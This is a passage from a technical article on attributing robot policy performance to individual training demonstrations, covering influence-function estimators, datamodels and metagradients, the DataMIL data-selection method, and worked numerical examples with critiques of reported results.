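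$$\min\{H,\ \delta H^2\}.$$

If mistakes did not spread, the loss would be about $\delta H$. For a run of 150 steps with $\delta=0.001$, that is 0.15 points, while the bound allows 22.5. The bound is quadratic in $H$ because a learner that goes wrong early may never recover and may lose the points for all the remaining steps. An error of a few millimetres can therefore make the run fail if it comes just before the shelf edge, but have no effect on the outcome once the cup is standing. Action influence does not reflect this difference.

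### The performance influence of a demonstration

Agia and colleagues apply the reweighting idea to a whole demonstration $\xi$. Its loss is the average over its $H$ steps,

$$\ell_{\text{traj}}(\xi;\theta)=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\ell(s,a;\pi_\theta).$$

Give this loss a small extra weight $w$ in training. The performance influence of the demonstration is the rate at which the policy's average return $J$ changes with $w$:

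$$\Psi_\pi(\xi)=\frac{dJ}{dw}\Big|_{w=0}=-\nabla J(\hat\theta)^{\top}\,C^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_{\text{traj}}(\xi;\hat\theta).$$

Here $C$ is still the Hessian of the training loss, and only the gradient of $J$ is new. That gradient is hard to compute because the average return depends on how the arm, the cup and the shelf behave, and engineers rarely have a formula for this that they can differentiate.

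A device from reinforcement learning, the log-derivative trick, gets around the problem. The average return is a sum over all possible rollouts $\tau$, each weighted by its probability:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_\tau p(\tau|\theta)\,R(\tau).$$

Changing the policy's weights does not change the return of a given rollout, only how probable the rollout is. Since $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$, the gradient is itself an average over rollouts, which one can estimate by running the robot:

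$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_\tau\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla\log p(\tau|\theta)\big].$$

The probability of a rollout is a product of three kinds of factor: the probability of the starting state, the probability that the policy assigns to each action, and the probability that the world answers each action with the next state. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. Neither the starting state nor the physics depends on the policy's weights, so their gradients are zero and only the policy's terms remain:

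$$\nabla\log p(\tau|\theta)=\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a'|s').$$

Putting this back into the definition turns every term into an action influence, and the result is

$$\Psi_\pi(\xi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[R(\tau)\,x_\tau(\xi)\big],\qquad x_\tau(\xi)=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{z'\in\tau}\,\sum_{z\in\xi}\Psi_a(z',z).$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are state-action pairs from the demonstration and the rollout, and $x_\tau$ is the demonstration's influence on the whole rollout. A demonstration scores well if it made the actions in successful runs more probable and the actions in failed runs less probable. When demonstrations differ in length, Agia and colleagues drop the $1/H$ and sum the influences over the steps, so a long demonstration counts for more, as it does in training.

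To apply the formula to the one-weight policy from the previous section, suppose that a run consists of a single action in state 2 and succeeds if the action exceeds 1. The policy draws its action from a bell curve centered at 1.2, so it succeeds 58% of the time. If each training pair counts as a one-step demonstration, the performance influence is −1.50 for (2,0), +1.00 for (2,2) and +0.25 for each copy of (1,1). The pair (2,0) had a positive influence on the action 1.0, which just fails the task, but it has a negative influence on performance. The predicted effect of deleting (2,0) is its performance influence divided by the four demonstrations, with the sign reversed. This is a rise of 0.375 in the average return, which would bring the success rate to 77%. Retraining without the pair raises it to 84%.

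*TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a method for choosing simulated demonstrations to help train a real robot, lists the conditions under which averaging over recorded rollouts gives an unbiased estimate. Besides the usual requirements on the training loss, the action influences must be exact, and the rollouts must be independent runs of the same policy. A small change in the weights must also not make any previously impossible run possible, which rules out a policy that always takes the same action in a given state. Since the average return is $2p-1$ for a success rate $p$, half the score estimates the effect on the success rate.

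### The procedure

The method of Agia and colleagues has five steps:

1. Take the trained policy, its training data, the demonstration to score, and any method for computing action influences.
2. Run the policy $m$ times, recording every state and action, and give each run its return.
3. Compute the action influence of every state-action pair in the demonstration on every pair in every rollout.
4. For each rollout, add up these influences and multiply by $R(\tau)/H$. Then average over the $m$ rollouts.
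5. Output this average as the demonstration's estimated performance influence.

For the cup robot, with 100 rollouts and 200 demonstrations of 150 steps each, step 3 involves 450 million pairs of moments. But an action influence is a product of two gradients with a fixed matrix between them, so, as Zhu and colleagues point out, one can first add up the gradients within each rollout and each demonstration. That leaves 20,000 products, and most of the remaining work is computing the gradients.

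Removing a demonstration with score $\Psi_\pi$ from a dataset of $n$ demonstrations should change the average return by about $-\Psi_\pi/n$, and adding a similar one should change it by about $+\Psi_\pi/n$. Agia and colleagues filter a dataset by removing the demonstrations with the lowest scores and extend one by adding the candidates with the highest scores.

### Four rollouts and three demonstrations

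In an invented example, a policy runs four times and succeeds in the first two runs. Three demonstrations, A, B and C (not the operators of the cup example), have the following influences on each run, already summed over all the actions and divided by $H$:

| Demonstration | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Score, returns +1, +1, −1, −1 | Score, returns 1, 1, 0, 0 | Score if all four fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
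| A | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.35 | 0.075 | −0.50 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 | +0.30 | 0.325 | −0.35 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.90 |

With returns of +1 and −1, A's score is (0.2 + 0.1 − 0.9 − 0.8)/4 = −0.35. A mostly supported the failures, so it is the first to remove. B mostly supported the successes. C influenced both failures at least as strongly as A did, but it scores zero because it influenced the successes just as much. A demonstration with no influence on any run would get the same score. C is therefore worth examining to find where the failed behaviour came from, but not to improve the success rate.

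If all four runs fail, every return is −1 and the score becomes the negative of the demonstration's average influence. C now ranks worst and B best, although their influences have not changed.

Zhu and colleagues also use the information that the single score discards. They list a demonstration's influence on each rollout and split the list into a part that follows the returns, which gives the score, and a remainder. They then select demonstrations with high scores and remainders that differ from one another. In tests where data from one simulator helped train a policy for another, this raised the success rate by an average of 2.1 percentage points over ranking by score alone. The gain is small, but it suggests that the remainder contains useful information.

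### The missing baseline

C's jump from the middle of the ranking to the bottom comes from a part of the score that has little to do with performance. Write $x_j$ for a demonstration's influence on rollout $j$, and $\bar R$ and $\bar x$ for the averages over the $m$ rollouts. The score then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}R_j\,x_j=\bar R\,\bar x+\mathrm{cov}(R,x).$$

The covariance is positive if the demonstration supports successes more than failures. The other term, $\bar R\,\bar x$, reflects only how strongly the demonstration supports the robot's behaviour in general. It is zero in the first version of the example, where half the runs succeed. The cup robot succeeds in 80% of its runs, so its average return is 0.6, and a demonstration that supports every run equally scores 0.6 times its average influence even though it doesn't affect the outcome. If the robot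 succeeded in 20% of its runs, the same demonstration would score −0.6 times its average influence.

This part would disappear with exact influences and many rollouts. The probabilities of all possible actions add up to one, so a demonstration that makes some actions more probable must make others less probable, and its influences on the policy's own actions average to zero. In practice this part can remain because a few dozen rollouts are a small sample, and because the surrogate that replaces the log-probability for diffusion policies need not average to zero.

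The values assigned to success and failure can therefore change the ranking. Agia and colleagues report that their method also works when failures count as 0 instead of −1, though this may take more rollouts. In the example, counting failures as 0 moves C from second place to first. *ATHENA* keeps +1 and −1 when it applies the same weighting to π0. Zhu and colleagues score demonstrations only on successful runs in their real-robot experiments, so a demonstration like C would rank first. They describe such a score as support for the observed successes.

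The standard remedy is to subtract a number, called a baseline, from every return before averaging. *Physical policy gradient theorem for in situ stochastic-adjoint training* (2026), which uses the same kind of estimator to train physical systems, notes that a baseline does not bias the result because the quantity it multiplies averages to zero. It also recommends computing each run's baseline from the other runs only. If the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the natural baseline is the probability of success. *Learning to Fold* (2026), which describes a prizewinning robot system for folding garments, notes that if the prediction of success is imperfect, subtracting only part of it reduces the variance more than subtracting all of it.

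Subtracting the average return leaves only the covariance. The rankings for the two labelling schemes in the table then agree, and if all four runs fail, every demonstration scores zero. Zero is the correct derivative for a policy that never succeeds, since a tiny reweighting would not make it succeed. Yet in one real-robot experiment where the policy failed every time, the uncorrected scores of Agia and colleagues still led to a much better dataset. Subtracting the average would have set all those scores to zero. In such a case the scores probably work by finding the demonstrations behind a behaviour the engineer already knows is bad.

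### Noise and the number of rollouts

The estimator gives every action in a run the same return, whether or not the action affected the outcome. If the robot picks up the cup perfectly and then hits the shelf edge, the demonstrations that taught the pick-up are also blamed for the failure. Other runs correct this error only on average.

Suppose the one-weight policy acts 150 times in state 2 during each run, and only one of those actions decides the outcome. The true performance influence stays the same, but the other 149 actions add random influences to the estimate. The noise in a single run is then about 16 times the size of the effect, so it takes about 244 rollouts to bring the standard error down to the size of the effect. With 25 rollouts, the estimate has the wrong sign more than a third of the time, which reverses the ranking. The noise should be less extreme for real policies, because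 different moments depend on partly different weights and because diffusion policies output several actions at once.

Subtracting the average return as a baseline would remove some of this noise. For a policy with success rate $p$, it multiplies the variance from irrelevant actions by $4p(1-p)$. This doesn't help at 50% success, but at 95% it cuts both the variance and the number of rollouts needed to about a fifth. Agia and colleagues don't use a baseline, but they mention variance reduction as a possible improvement.

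They do test another way to steady the ranking, a quality score that ignores the returns:

$$\Psi_{\text{qual}}(\xi)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\tau}\Big[\max_{(s',a')\in\tau}\ \min_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi_a-\min_{(s',a')\in\tau}\ \max_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi_a\Big].$$

It penalises demonstrations with extreme influences, positive or negative, on the theory that these recordings are noisy. A variant of the method rescales both scores to a common range and averages them. Agia and colleagues expect this to reduce variance on tasks that require precise motion but introduce a bias on other tasks, since a demonstration can be unusual without being harmful.

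Agia and colleagues point out that the ranking does not require precise scores, only that helpful demonstrations rank above harmful ones. To see how many rollouts this takes, they computed the scores from 1, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 rollouts on three simulated tasks from the RoboMimic benchmark, whose demonstrations come from several people and have human-assigned quality labels. The results settled at 25 to 50 rollouts on Lift and Square, and at 50 to 100 on Transport, a harder task for two arms. The pattern was similar for policies that use camera images and policies that receive the state directly. On the real robot, they used only 25 rollouts per task.

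The average quality label of the demonstrations that the method chose stabilized in these tests, but Agia and colleagues did not retrain policies for each number of rollouts, and their results show that better-labelled data does not always produce better policies. The comparison also stops at 100 rollouts, so it is not clear that 100 are enough on Transport.

The number of runs matters less than the number of failures among them. A policy that succeeds 80% of the time fails about five times in 25 runs, so all the information about failure comes from those five. A fault that occurs in one run out of 100 has a 78% chance of not appearing in 25 runs at all. An engineer investigating a rare accident would need far more runs, or a way to make the accident more likely.

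### Following the effect through known dynamics

When engineers have equations for a machine's motion, they can calculate how an action changes the next state instead of observing it over many runs. *IF-CPS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for cyber-physical systems, which are computer-controlled physical processes. The controllers learn by behaviour cloning, as robot policies do. The method starts from one test run $\tau$ in which the controller breaks a safety limit, and scores each demonstration by its responsibility for the violation. High scores mark the suspected demonstrations, whereas low scores mark them in the convention for performance influence.

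The three variants share one formula:

$$I(\xi,\tau)=-\Big(\sum_{t}\omega_t\,\nabla_\theta Q_t(\hat\theta)\Big)^{\top}C^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(\xi;\hat\theta),$$

where $L(\xi;\hat\theta)$ is the loss on the demonstration, $Q_t$ is what the method measures at step $t$ of the test run, and $\omega_t$ is the weight of that step.

Safety influence measures how close the run comes to breaking a limit. Each limit is a function $g$ that must not exceed zero, such as a room's temperature minus 26 °C. A smooth curve, $\phi_\beta(g)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta g})$, replaces the abrupt boundary, and every step has weight 1. The gradient at each step is a chain of four factors:

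$$\sigma(\beta g)\cdot\nabla_s g^{\top}\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\cdot\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta.$$

From right to left, these give how the policy's weights affect the action, how the action affects the next state (through the equations of motion $f$), and how that state affects the limit. The factor $\sigma(\beta g)$ is near 1 for a violation, one half at the boundary and near 0 well inside the limit. The chain covers a single step, so it misses an action that sends the machine towards a violation ten steps later.

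Trajectory influence measures the controller's error against a reference action at each step and gives step $t$ the weight $0.99^t$, on the grounds that early errors compound. Over a run of 200 steps, this puts about 73% of the weight on the first half. The paper reports 42%, which doesn't match its formula. The variant needs no equations of motion, but it needs a correct action for every state in the test run. If the reference actions come from the controller itself, and it always takes its preferred action, the error and its gradient are both zero.

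Propagated influence uses the same error and multiplies the weight by a measure of the machine's sensitivity:

$$\omega_t=0.99^t\,\big\|\Phi(t,0)\big\|_2,\qquad \Phi(t,0)=\prod_{k<t}\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial s}+\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\frac{\partial\pi_\theta}{\partial s}\Big)_k.$$

Each factor in the product describes how a small disturbance in the state grows or shrinks in one step with the controller running, and the norm of the product gives the largest growth from the start of the run to step $t$. But compounding depends on how much an error at step $t$ grows afterwards. If disturbances grow by 10% a step, the formula gives step 20 a weight of about 5.5 and the first step a weight of 1, although an error at the first step has the most time to grow.

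The routes differ in what engineers must know:

| Route | Knowledge of the dynamics | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Performance influence | none | repeated runs of the robot, each with a success or failure label |
| Safety influence | effect of each action on the next state | limits written as differentiable functions |
| Trajectory influence | none | a reference action for each state in the test run |
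| Propagated influence | effects of both state and action on the next state | reference actions |

Li and colleagues advise engineers without a reliable model to use only the safety and trajectory variants. But the safety gradient contains $\partial f/\partial a$, so that variant also needs a model, at least for one step. The paper mentions using recorded states instead, but those do not depend on the policy's weights, so the gradient would be zero.

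### How well the known-dynamics route works

Li and colleagues tested the method on six small simulated systems. Three are standard control exercises (balancing a pole on a cart, swinging a pendulum and landing a spacecraft). The others are a drone flying a figure of eight, the heating of several rooms and a chemical reactor. Each controller was a small network trained on 100 expert demonstrations. They corrupted 5% to 20% of the demonstrations and tried to identify them from the scores. They measured success with AUROC, the probability that a faulty demonstration is scored as more suspect than a good one, so 0.5 is chance.

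At 10% corruption, the average of the three variants did better than the ordinary influence function on five of the six systems:

| System | Ordinary influence function | Three variants combined | Best single variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 0.63 | 0.90 | propagated, 0.85 |
| Pendulum | 0.63 | 1.00 | safety, 0.93 |
| Spacecraft landing | 0.68 | 0.67 | safety, 0.72 |
| Drone | 0.33 | 0.67 | propagated, 0.70 |
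| Heating | 0.50 | 0.92 | trajectory, 0.80 |
| Reactor | 0.33 | 0.73 | trajectory, 0.70 |

Propagated influence, which needs the most knowledge of the dynamics, was the best single variant on only two systems. Across all corruption rates, the paper reports 18 wins, 2 ties and 4 losses against the ordinary influence function, but the averages in its table give 20 wins, 3 ties and 1 loss.

Each of these averages comes from three training runs, and Li and colleagues warn that the drone results vary widely. The drone's 0.67 has a standard deviation of 0.47, which is what two perfect rankings and one reversed ranking would give. In the reversed case, an engineer who removed the highest-ranked demonstrations would delete good ones and keep the faulty ones. The ordinary influence function scored 0.00 on the drone at 5% corruption, so it ranked every faulty demonstration below every good one. Flipping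 the sign of its scores would make that ranking perfect, so part of the advantage over the ordinary method may come from getting the direction of the ranking right.

Li and colleagues also report that the scores are higher near the safety limits, with a rank correlation of 0.55 for the pendulum and between 0.18 and 0.41 for the other systems. Safety influence gives more weight to states near a limit by design, so this mostly confirms that the formula works as intended. Testing whether the high-scoring demonstrations caused a given violation would require retraining without them and running the same scenario again. Li and colleagues do retrain after removing suspect demonstrations, but they show the recovery only as plotted trajectories for three of the systems.

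The same group has checked its calculations against retraining in linear systems. *Influence Functions for Data Attribution in System Identification and LQR Control* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied controllers computed from a model fitted to recorded motion, so the data affect the controller only indirectly. On systems with 2 to 10 state variables, the influence scores correlated above 0.99 with the results of retraining without each recording. *Trajectory Influence Functions for Stochastic LQR* (2026) extends this to systems with random disturbances and finds near-perfect agreement with retraining on linear machines and on a drone close to hovering.

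A robot that puts cups on shelves is far from meeting these conditions. Its state includes camera images, so $f$ would have to predict the next image. Contact with the shelf edge also changes the motion abruptly, and the derivatives in the known-dynamics formulas are least reliable at such changes. The estimator of Agia and colleagues avoids both problems by using the robot's own runs instead of the equations, but it needs enough failures to learn from.

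## Datamodels: predicting performance from the choice of demonstrations

Datamodels estimate the same kind of effect as influence functions, but from repeated training runs instead of a derivative. Engineers train many versions of the policy, each on a different random subset of the demonstrations, and record how well each version performs. They then fit a simple function that predicts performance from which demonstrations were included. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) developed the approach on image classifiers, and *DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to robots.

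### Fitting a score to each demonstration

Let $w_i$ be 1 if example $i$ is in the training subset and 0 if it is not, and let $M(w)$ be the performance of a policy trained on that subset. A linear datamodel predicts

$$\hat M(w)=\tau_0+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tau_i\,w_i.$$

The number $\tau_i$ is the attribution score of example $i$, and a positive score means that including the example helps. To find the scores, engineers train $m$ policies on random subsets $w^{(1)},\dots,w^{(m)}$ and minimise

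$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(M(w^{(j)})-\hat M(w^{(j)})\big)^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\tau_i|.$$

The last term pushes the scores of examples that hardly matter to zero. The function uses only information about which recordings were included, not their content.

Take three demonstrations and train a policy on each pair. Suppose that the policy trained on {1,2} succeeds 70% of the time, the one trained on {1,3} 30%, and the one trained on {2,3} 40%. Leaving out the constant and the penalty, the scores must satisfy

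$$\tau_1+\tau_2=0.7,\qquad \tau_1+\tau_3=0.3,\qquad \tau_2+\tau_3=0.4.$$

Adding the three equations and halving the result gives $\tau_1+\tau_2+\tau_3=0.7$. Subtracting each equation from this total gives $\tau_3=0$, $\tau_2=0.4$ and $\tau_1=0.3$. The forecast for a policy trained on all three demonstrations is therefore 70%, and demonstration 3 appears to add nothing.

Suppose the engineers train on all three and the policy succeeds only 55% of the time, 15 points below the prediction. The gap comes from interaction between the demonstrations. Demonstration 3 might use a grip that does no harm when combined with either of the others alone but lowers the success rate when the policy trains on all three. A sum of separate scores cannot express this. The error also doesn't show up in the fit, because three scores can always match three measurements exactly, so it can only be found by testing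 a subset that was not used in the fit.

The scores and the forecast also depend on the constant $\tau_0$. If it were 0.2, the scores 0.2, 0.3 and −0.1 would match the same three measurements, and the forecast for training on all three demonstrations would be 60%. Both versions fit equally well because every subset has two members. The ranking is the same in both, but demonstration 3 changes from neutral to harmful. When all subsets are about the same size, the order of the scores is therefore more reliable than their signs.

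If each success rate in the example came from 25 rollouts, rollout noise alone would give each score a standard error of about 8 percentage points, and differences between training runs would add to it. The number of policies needed also grows with the dataset. Without a penalty, fitting 200 scores for the cup robot takes at least 200 trained policies, or 5,000 rollouts at 25 per policy.

Performance influence, the score from the previous section, has the same additive form, and Agia and colleagues describe their estimate as a linear datamodel. They note that picking the top-ranked demonstrations ignores interactions between them, which can limit the gains when the selected set is large.

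### How well a sum can predict

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea on image classifiers that take little compute to train. Their main dataset, CIFAR-10, has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They trained 300,000 classifiers on random halves of it. Each took 17 seconds on one A100 graphics processor (GPU), for a total of about 59 GPU-days. They used the same classifiers for all 10,000 test images and fitted a separate set of scores for each image.

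Datamodels predicted the margin, which is the classifier's score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one. A right-or-wrong result would not have shown how close the decision was. Success in a robot rollout is also a yes-or-no result, so engineers have to average many rollouts to get a usable number.

On new random halves of the data, the predictions correlated above 0.99 with the average margin of 100 classifiers trained on each half. Ilyas and colleagues also removed groups of 10 to 1,280 images, chosen by several rules. The predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.96, although the datamodels had been fitted only to random halves. The researchers estimated that, for about half of the test images, removing about 0.4% of the training set was enough to make the classifier wrong. When they retrained to check these estimates on 300 test images, the removal caused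 the error for over 90% of them.

These results show that a sum can describe the training of a deep network surprisingly well. They also depended on training a very large number of models and on the penalty. Datamodels fitted to 300,000 classifiers with no penalty predicted new subsets worse than datamodels fitted to 10,000 classifiers with a well-chosen penalty. Ilyas and colleagues do not expect the linear form to hold for every possible subset, and they found that the subset size used for fitting affected which kinds of removal a datamodel predicted best. This approach is impractical for a robot policy that takes hours to train, unless the policy is small.

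### Differentiating through the training run

The metagradient estimator avoids most of the retraining. It lets each $w_i$ take any value between 0 and 1, so that a weight of 0.5 halves the example's loss during training, and asks how fast final performance changes with each weight. With $w_0$ standing for the full dataset, where every weight is 1, the estimate is

$$M(w)\approx M(w_0)+\nabla_w M(w_0)^{\top}(w-w_0).$$

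The entries of the gradient are the scores. This gradient is the influence function from the earlier sections, except that the calculation follows the actual training run step by step instead of assuming that training has reached a minimum.

For example, the one-weight policy outputs $\theta s$ and trains on the pairs (1,1), (1,1), (2,2) and (2,0). Starting from $\theta=0$, two gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.2 move $\theta$ to 0.30 and then to 0.45. At $\theta=0$ the pair (2,0) has zero gradient, so its weight in the loss has no effect on the first step. At 0.30 its gradient is 1.2, so its effect on the final $\theta$ is $-0.2\times1.2/4=-0.06$. The pair (2,2) affects both steps. It adds 0.20 to $\theta$ in the first step, which the second step shrinks to 0.10 because $\theta$ moves up less when it is already higher. It adds another 0.14 in the second step, for a total effect of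 0.24.

Repeating the two steps without (2,0) gives 0.51, an increase of 0.06, as predicted. Without (2,2) the result is 0.17, a drop of 0.28 rather than the predicted 0.24. Koh and Liang's formula predicted a much larger shift of 0.24 for deleting (2,0) because it describes a policy trained until the loss stops falling.

With thousands of examples, it is far cheaper to do this calculation backwards. Let $s_t$ be the state of training after step $t$, meaning the policy's weights and the optimiser's internal values, and let each step compute $s_{t+1}=h_t(s_t,w)$. The chain rule gives

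$$\nabla_w M=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\partial M}{\partial s_{t+1}}\,\frac{\partial h_t(s_t,w)}{\partial w}.$$

One backward pass through training, from the last state to the first, computes the scores of all examples together. The pass needs every intermediate state in reverse order, and storing them all takes too much space. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2025) solves this with an algorithm called REPLAY, which stores a few states and recreates the others by rerunning training from the nearest stored one. This works if the data order and all other randomness stay fixed. For $T$ training steps split into $k$ segments at each level, REPLAY stores on the order of $k\log_k T$ states and runs training $1+\log_k T$ times. With 1,024 steps and $k=32$, that is about 64 states and three training runs, regardless of the number of demonstrations.

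Unlike the regression, the estimator needs a differentiable performance measure, which rules out the success rate of a real robot. It also needs training to respond smoothly to small changes in the weights. Engstrom and colleagues found that the metagradients of standard training routines were often infinite and generally unhelpful. They fixed this for an image classifier with changes such as a wider network and a scaled-down final layer, which slightly reduced accuracy. Even then, the estimate is only a linear approximation around the full dataset. Ilyas and Engstrom report that it is nearly perfect when few examples are dropped and weaker when many are.

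### How DataMIL scores robot data

DataMIL uses datamodels to choose training data, rather than to find the cause of a failure such as a dropped cup. An engineer has a few demonstrations of a new task, called the target data, and wants to know which parts of a large archive of recordings of other tasks to train on as well. Dass and colleagues adapt datamodels to this setting in three ways.

They score groups of state-action pairs instead of single ones, because each pair appears only a few times during training and its effect is small and hard to measure. For the LIBERO simulated tasks, they cut demonstrations into segments of 15 steps, which gave better policies than segments of 30 steps or whole demonstrations. On larger archives, they score whole demonstrations because each example appears even less often.

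Dass and colleagues also add half of the target demonstrations to the archive for the training runs that produce the scores, and keep the other half for evaluation. If the archive comes from other robots, cameras and rooms, a policy trained on it alone may be so far from the target task that its response to any one recording means little. They do this only for real robots, because their simulated archives already resemble the target tasks.

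The third change replaces the success rate with the held-out loss, the policy's error in predicting actions on demonstrations kept out of training. The performance measure becomes

$$\hat M(\pi)=-\frac{1}{|D_{\text{target}}|}\sum_{(s,a)\in D_{\text{target}}}\ell(s,a;\pi),$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary training loss for the type of policy, such as the noise-prediction error of a diffusion policy. The minus sign makes a higher value better, so positive scores mark helpful data. Engstrom and colleagues differentiate the loss itself, so in their convention positive scores mark harmful data. DataMIL's published algorithm keeps their update rule, which removes examples with positive scores, although its own measure has the opposite sign. Followed literally, it would drop the helpful examples, so anyone implementing it should check the direction.

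Once each group has a score, the engineer keeps the top few per cent and trains a final policy, drawing half of the training examples from the target data and half from the selected archive data.

For large policies, Dass and colleagues compute metagradients through only the last 100 training steps (of 2,100 for LIBERO and 5,100 for the real-robot archive), because differentiating through the whole run would take too much computation. They adjust the training set according to the result, repeat this 20 or 30 times and average the gradients. The scores therefore mostly measure an example's effect near the end of a short run, while the final policies train for 10,000 or 50,000 steps.

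### Three estimators on one task

To find out what the shortcuts cost, Dass and colleagues compared three ways of scoring the same archive for a simulated task called pick-place-wall, from the MetaWorld benchmark:

- regression on success rates measured in rollouts
- regression on held-out loss
- metagradients of held-out loss

They used each method to select the top 10% of the archive, trained a policy on that selection and measured its real success rate. Regression on rollouts gave the best policy. Using held-out loss instead of rollouts lowered success marginally, and using metagradients instead of regression lowered it a little more. The policies trained on selected data succeeded about seven times as often as a policy trained on the whole archive, and a policy trained on the target demonstrations alone failed almost every time.

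Replacing rollouts with held-out loss also made results only slightly worse on three other MetaWorld tasks (closing a box, unplugging a peg and turning a dial). Dass and colleagues ran the metagradient comparison only on pick-place-wall, so the evidence that metagradients select demonstrations nearly as well as thousands of retrained policies comes from one simulated task with a small policy.

### Results on larger archives

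MetaWorld has 50 tasks. The archive combined 4,000 episodes from scripted experts with a million steps from a reinforcement-learning agent that succeeded 21% of the time on average. Each target task had 5 expert demonstrations. With the regression estimator and three random seeds per policy, Dass and colleagues report a 10% gain in average success over the best competing method. The competing methods select data whose states, actions or both resemble those in the target demonstrations.

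The LIBERO experiment used Octo, an open-source robot policy, with 4,500 human demonstrations as the archive and ten longer tasks as targets. Each target task had 5 demonstrations, and each selection method chose 10% of the archive. Dass and colleagues tested every method on every task with 50 rollouts on each of 5 seeds, or 2,500 rollouts per method. DataMIL's average success rate was 37.8%, against 27.7% for training on everything and 21.5% for training on the target demonstrations alone. But the three strongest resemblance methods scored 36.4%, 35.4% and 35.0%. DataMIL's lead of 1.4 points is smaller than the standard error of the difference, about 1.7 points if the runs are independent, and DataMIL was the best method on only two of the ten tasks.

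Dass and colleagues also used five of these ten tasks to choose settings such as segment length. On the other five, DataMIL averages 19.4%, slightly behind two of the resemblance methods at 20.6% and 19.9%. LIBERO has one type of robot and one camera view, so images that look alike often come from related tasks. DataMIL mostly picked recordings with the same objects and layout as the target, so it gains little over a search by resemblance on LIBERO.

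The picture is different for real robots. The archive was Open X-Embodiment, a pool of datasets from many laboratories and types of robot, of which Dass and colleagues used up to 24 datasets with about 300,000 recordings. None of the test tasks appears in it. Each method selected between 0.5% and 1% of the archive to fine-tune Octo:

| Task | Target demonstrations | Trials per method | Target data only | Random archive data | Best resemblance method | DataMIL |
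|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, Franka arm | 10 | 14 | 21.4% | 35.7% | 57.1% | 50.0% |
| Pouch, Franka arm | 30 | 17 | 17.6% | 17.6% | 41.2% | 70.6% |
| Sink, Tiago robot | 20 | 39 | 33.3% | 43.6% | 46.2% | 64.1% |
| Three tasks, Franka arm | 40 | 32 | 9.4% | 26.6% | 50.0% | 59.4% |

The three tasks in the last row were putting bread in a bowl, putting a napkin in a drawer and opening a drawer, with half credit for partial success. On the ball task, DataMIL and the best resemblance method differ by one trial out of 14. DataMIL did better in all the other rows, including the one for the Tiago robot, a type that is absent from the archive. Across all 102 trials, DataMIL succeeded in 63 and the best single resemblance method in 44. A gap of that size is unlikely to come from luck in the trials alone, but each method had only one training run per task, so luck in training could account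 for part of it. Jeong and colleagues' runs with Octo on LIBERO varied by several points between seeds.

Octo had already trained on these 24 datasets before Dass and colleagues started, so their scores estimate the value of showing the policy a recording again during fine-tuning. The scores don't estimate how the policy would behave if the recording had been left out of pretraining, which someone tracing a fault to pretraining would want to know.

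### What the scores cost to compute

For the regression estimator on MetaWorld, Dass and colleagues trained about 10,000 small policies, each on a random 10% of the archive. This took 8 hours on eight A100 GPUs. The policies do not depend on the target task, so the team computed held-out losses for all 50 tasks with the same policies, which reduced the compute to one or two GPU-hours per task. Training 10,000 copies of Octo would be impractical, so they used the metagradient estimator for that model.

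Training with metagradients is three to five times slower than ordinary training. For LIBERO it took 16 to 20 hours on four A5000 GPUs, about as long as two of the resemblance methods need to train their image encoders. For Open X-Embodiment it took three to four days on four A100s. Dass and colleagues list this as a limitation, since it takes several times as much compute as training a policy on all the data. But the calculation needs no robot or human supervision.

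### Held-out loss or rollouts

Dass and colleagues concede that held-out loss is often a noisy predictor of performance in robotics, but argue that it is still informative enough to guide data selection. Agia and colleagues object that behaviour-cloning loss does not always reflect how a policy performs when its own actions determine what it senses next, a problem they call objective mismatch. The compounding errors described in the previous section are one cause of this mismatch.

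The MetaWorld comparison supports using held-out loss, but the selection problem was fairly easy. About three quarters of the steps in that archive came from the unreliable agent, and the rest came from experts, including experts on the target task. Any measure that rejects clumsy data and unrelated tasks will select well there, so the rankings by loss and by success are unlikely to differ much.

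The choice of measure should matter more in the datasets of Agia and colleagues, where every demonstration succeeds. In one experiment, they trained a robot to tuck a bin under a receptacle, using twice as many demonstrations of sliding the bin as of picking it up. They then shifted the weight inside the bin so that sliding failed. Held-out demonstrations from the original recordings would still mostly show sliding, so a lower loss on them would favour sliding even though it no longer works. This is an inference from the set-up, since neither group tested its method against the other's.

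The LIBERO experiments also count against plain held-out loss. Dass and colleagues doubled the weight of errors just before a grasp and found that this significantly improved the selection. An unweighted average treats an error in mid-air the same as an error at the object, and correcting this relied on people knowing which moments matter. Rollout outcomes also contain that information, but it takes many rollouts to extract it.

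If the cup robot's engineers hold out demonstrations by A and B, C's low lifts would raise the held-out loss and look harmful, but if they hold out some of C's demonstrations, the same lifts would look helpful. Neither loss would include the moment when the cup hits the shelf edge, because no operator recorded that state. Scores based on held-out loss can show which data helps the policy imitate good demonstrations, but they contain no information about an observed failure.

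Using rollouts instead does not require thousands of policies. Performance influence needs a few dozen rollouts of a single policy, but its derivation relies on approximations and its estimate is noisy. Held-out loss is more attractive when the archive is huge and varied, robot time is scarce, and the aim is to find useful data for a new task. The case for rollouts is much stronger when the aim is to explain why a trained robot fails.

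### Why the best and worst examples look alike

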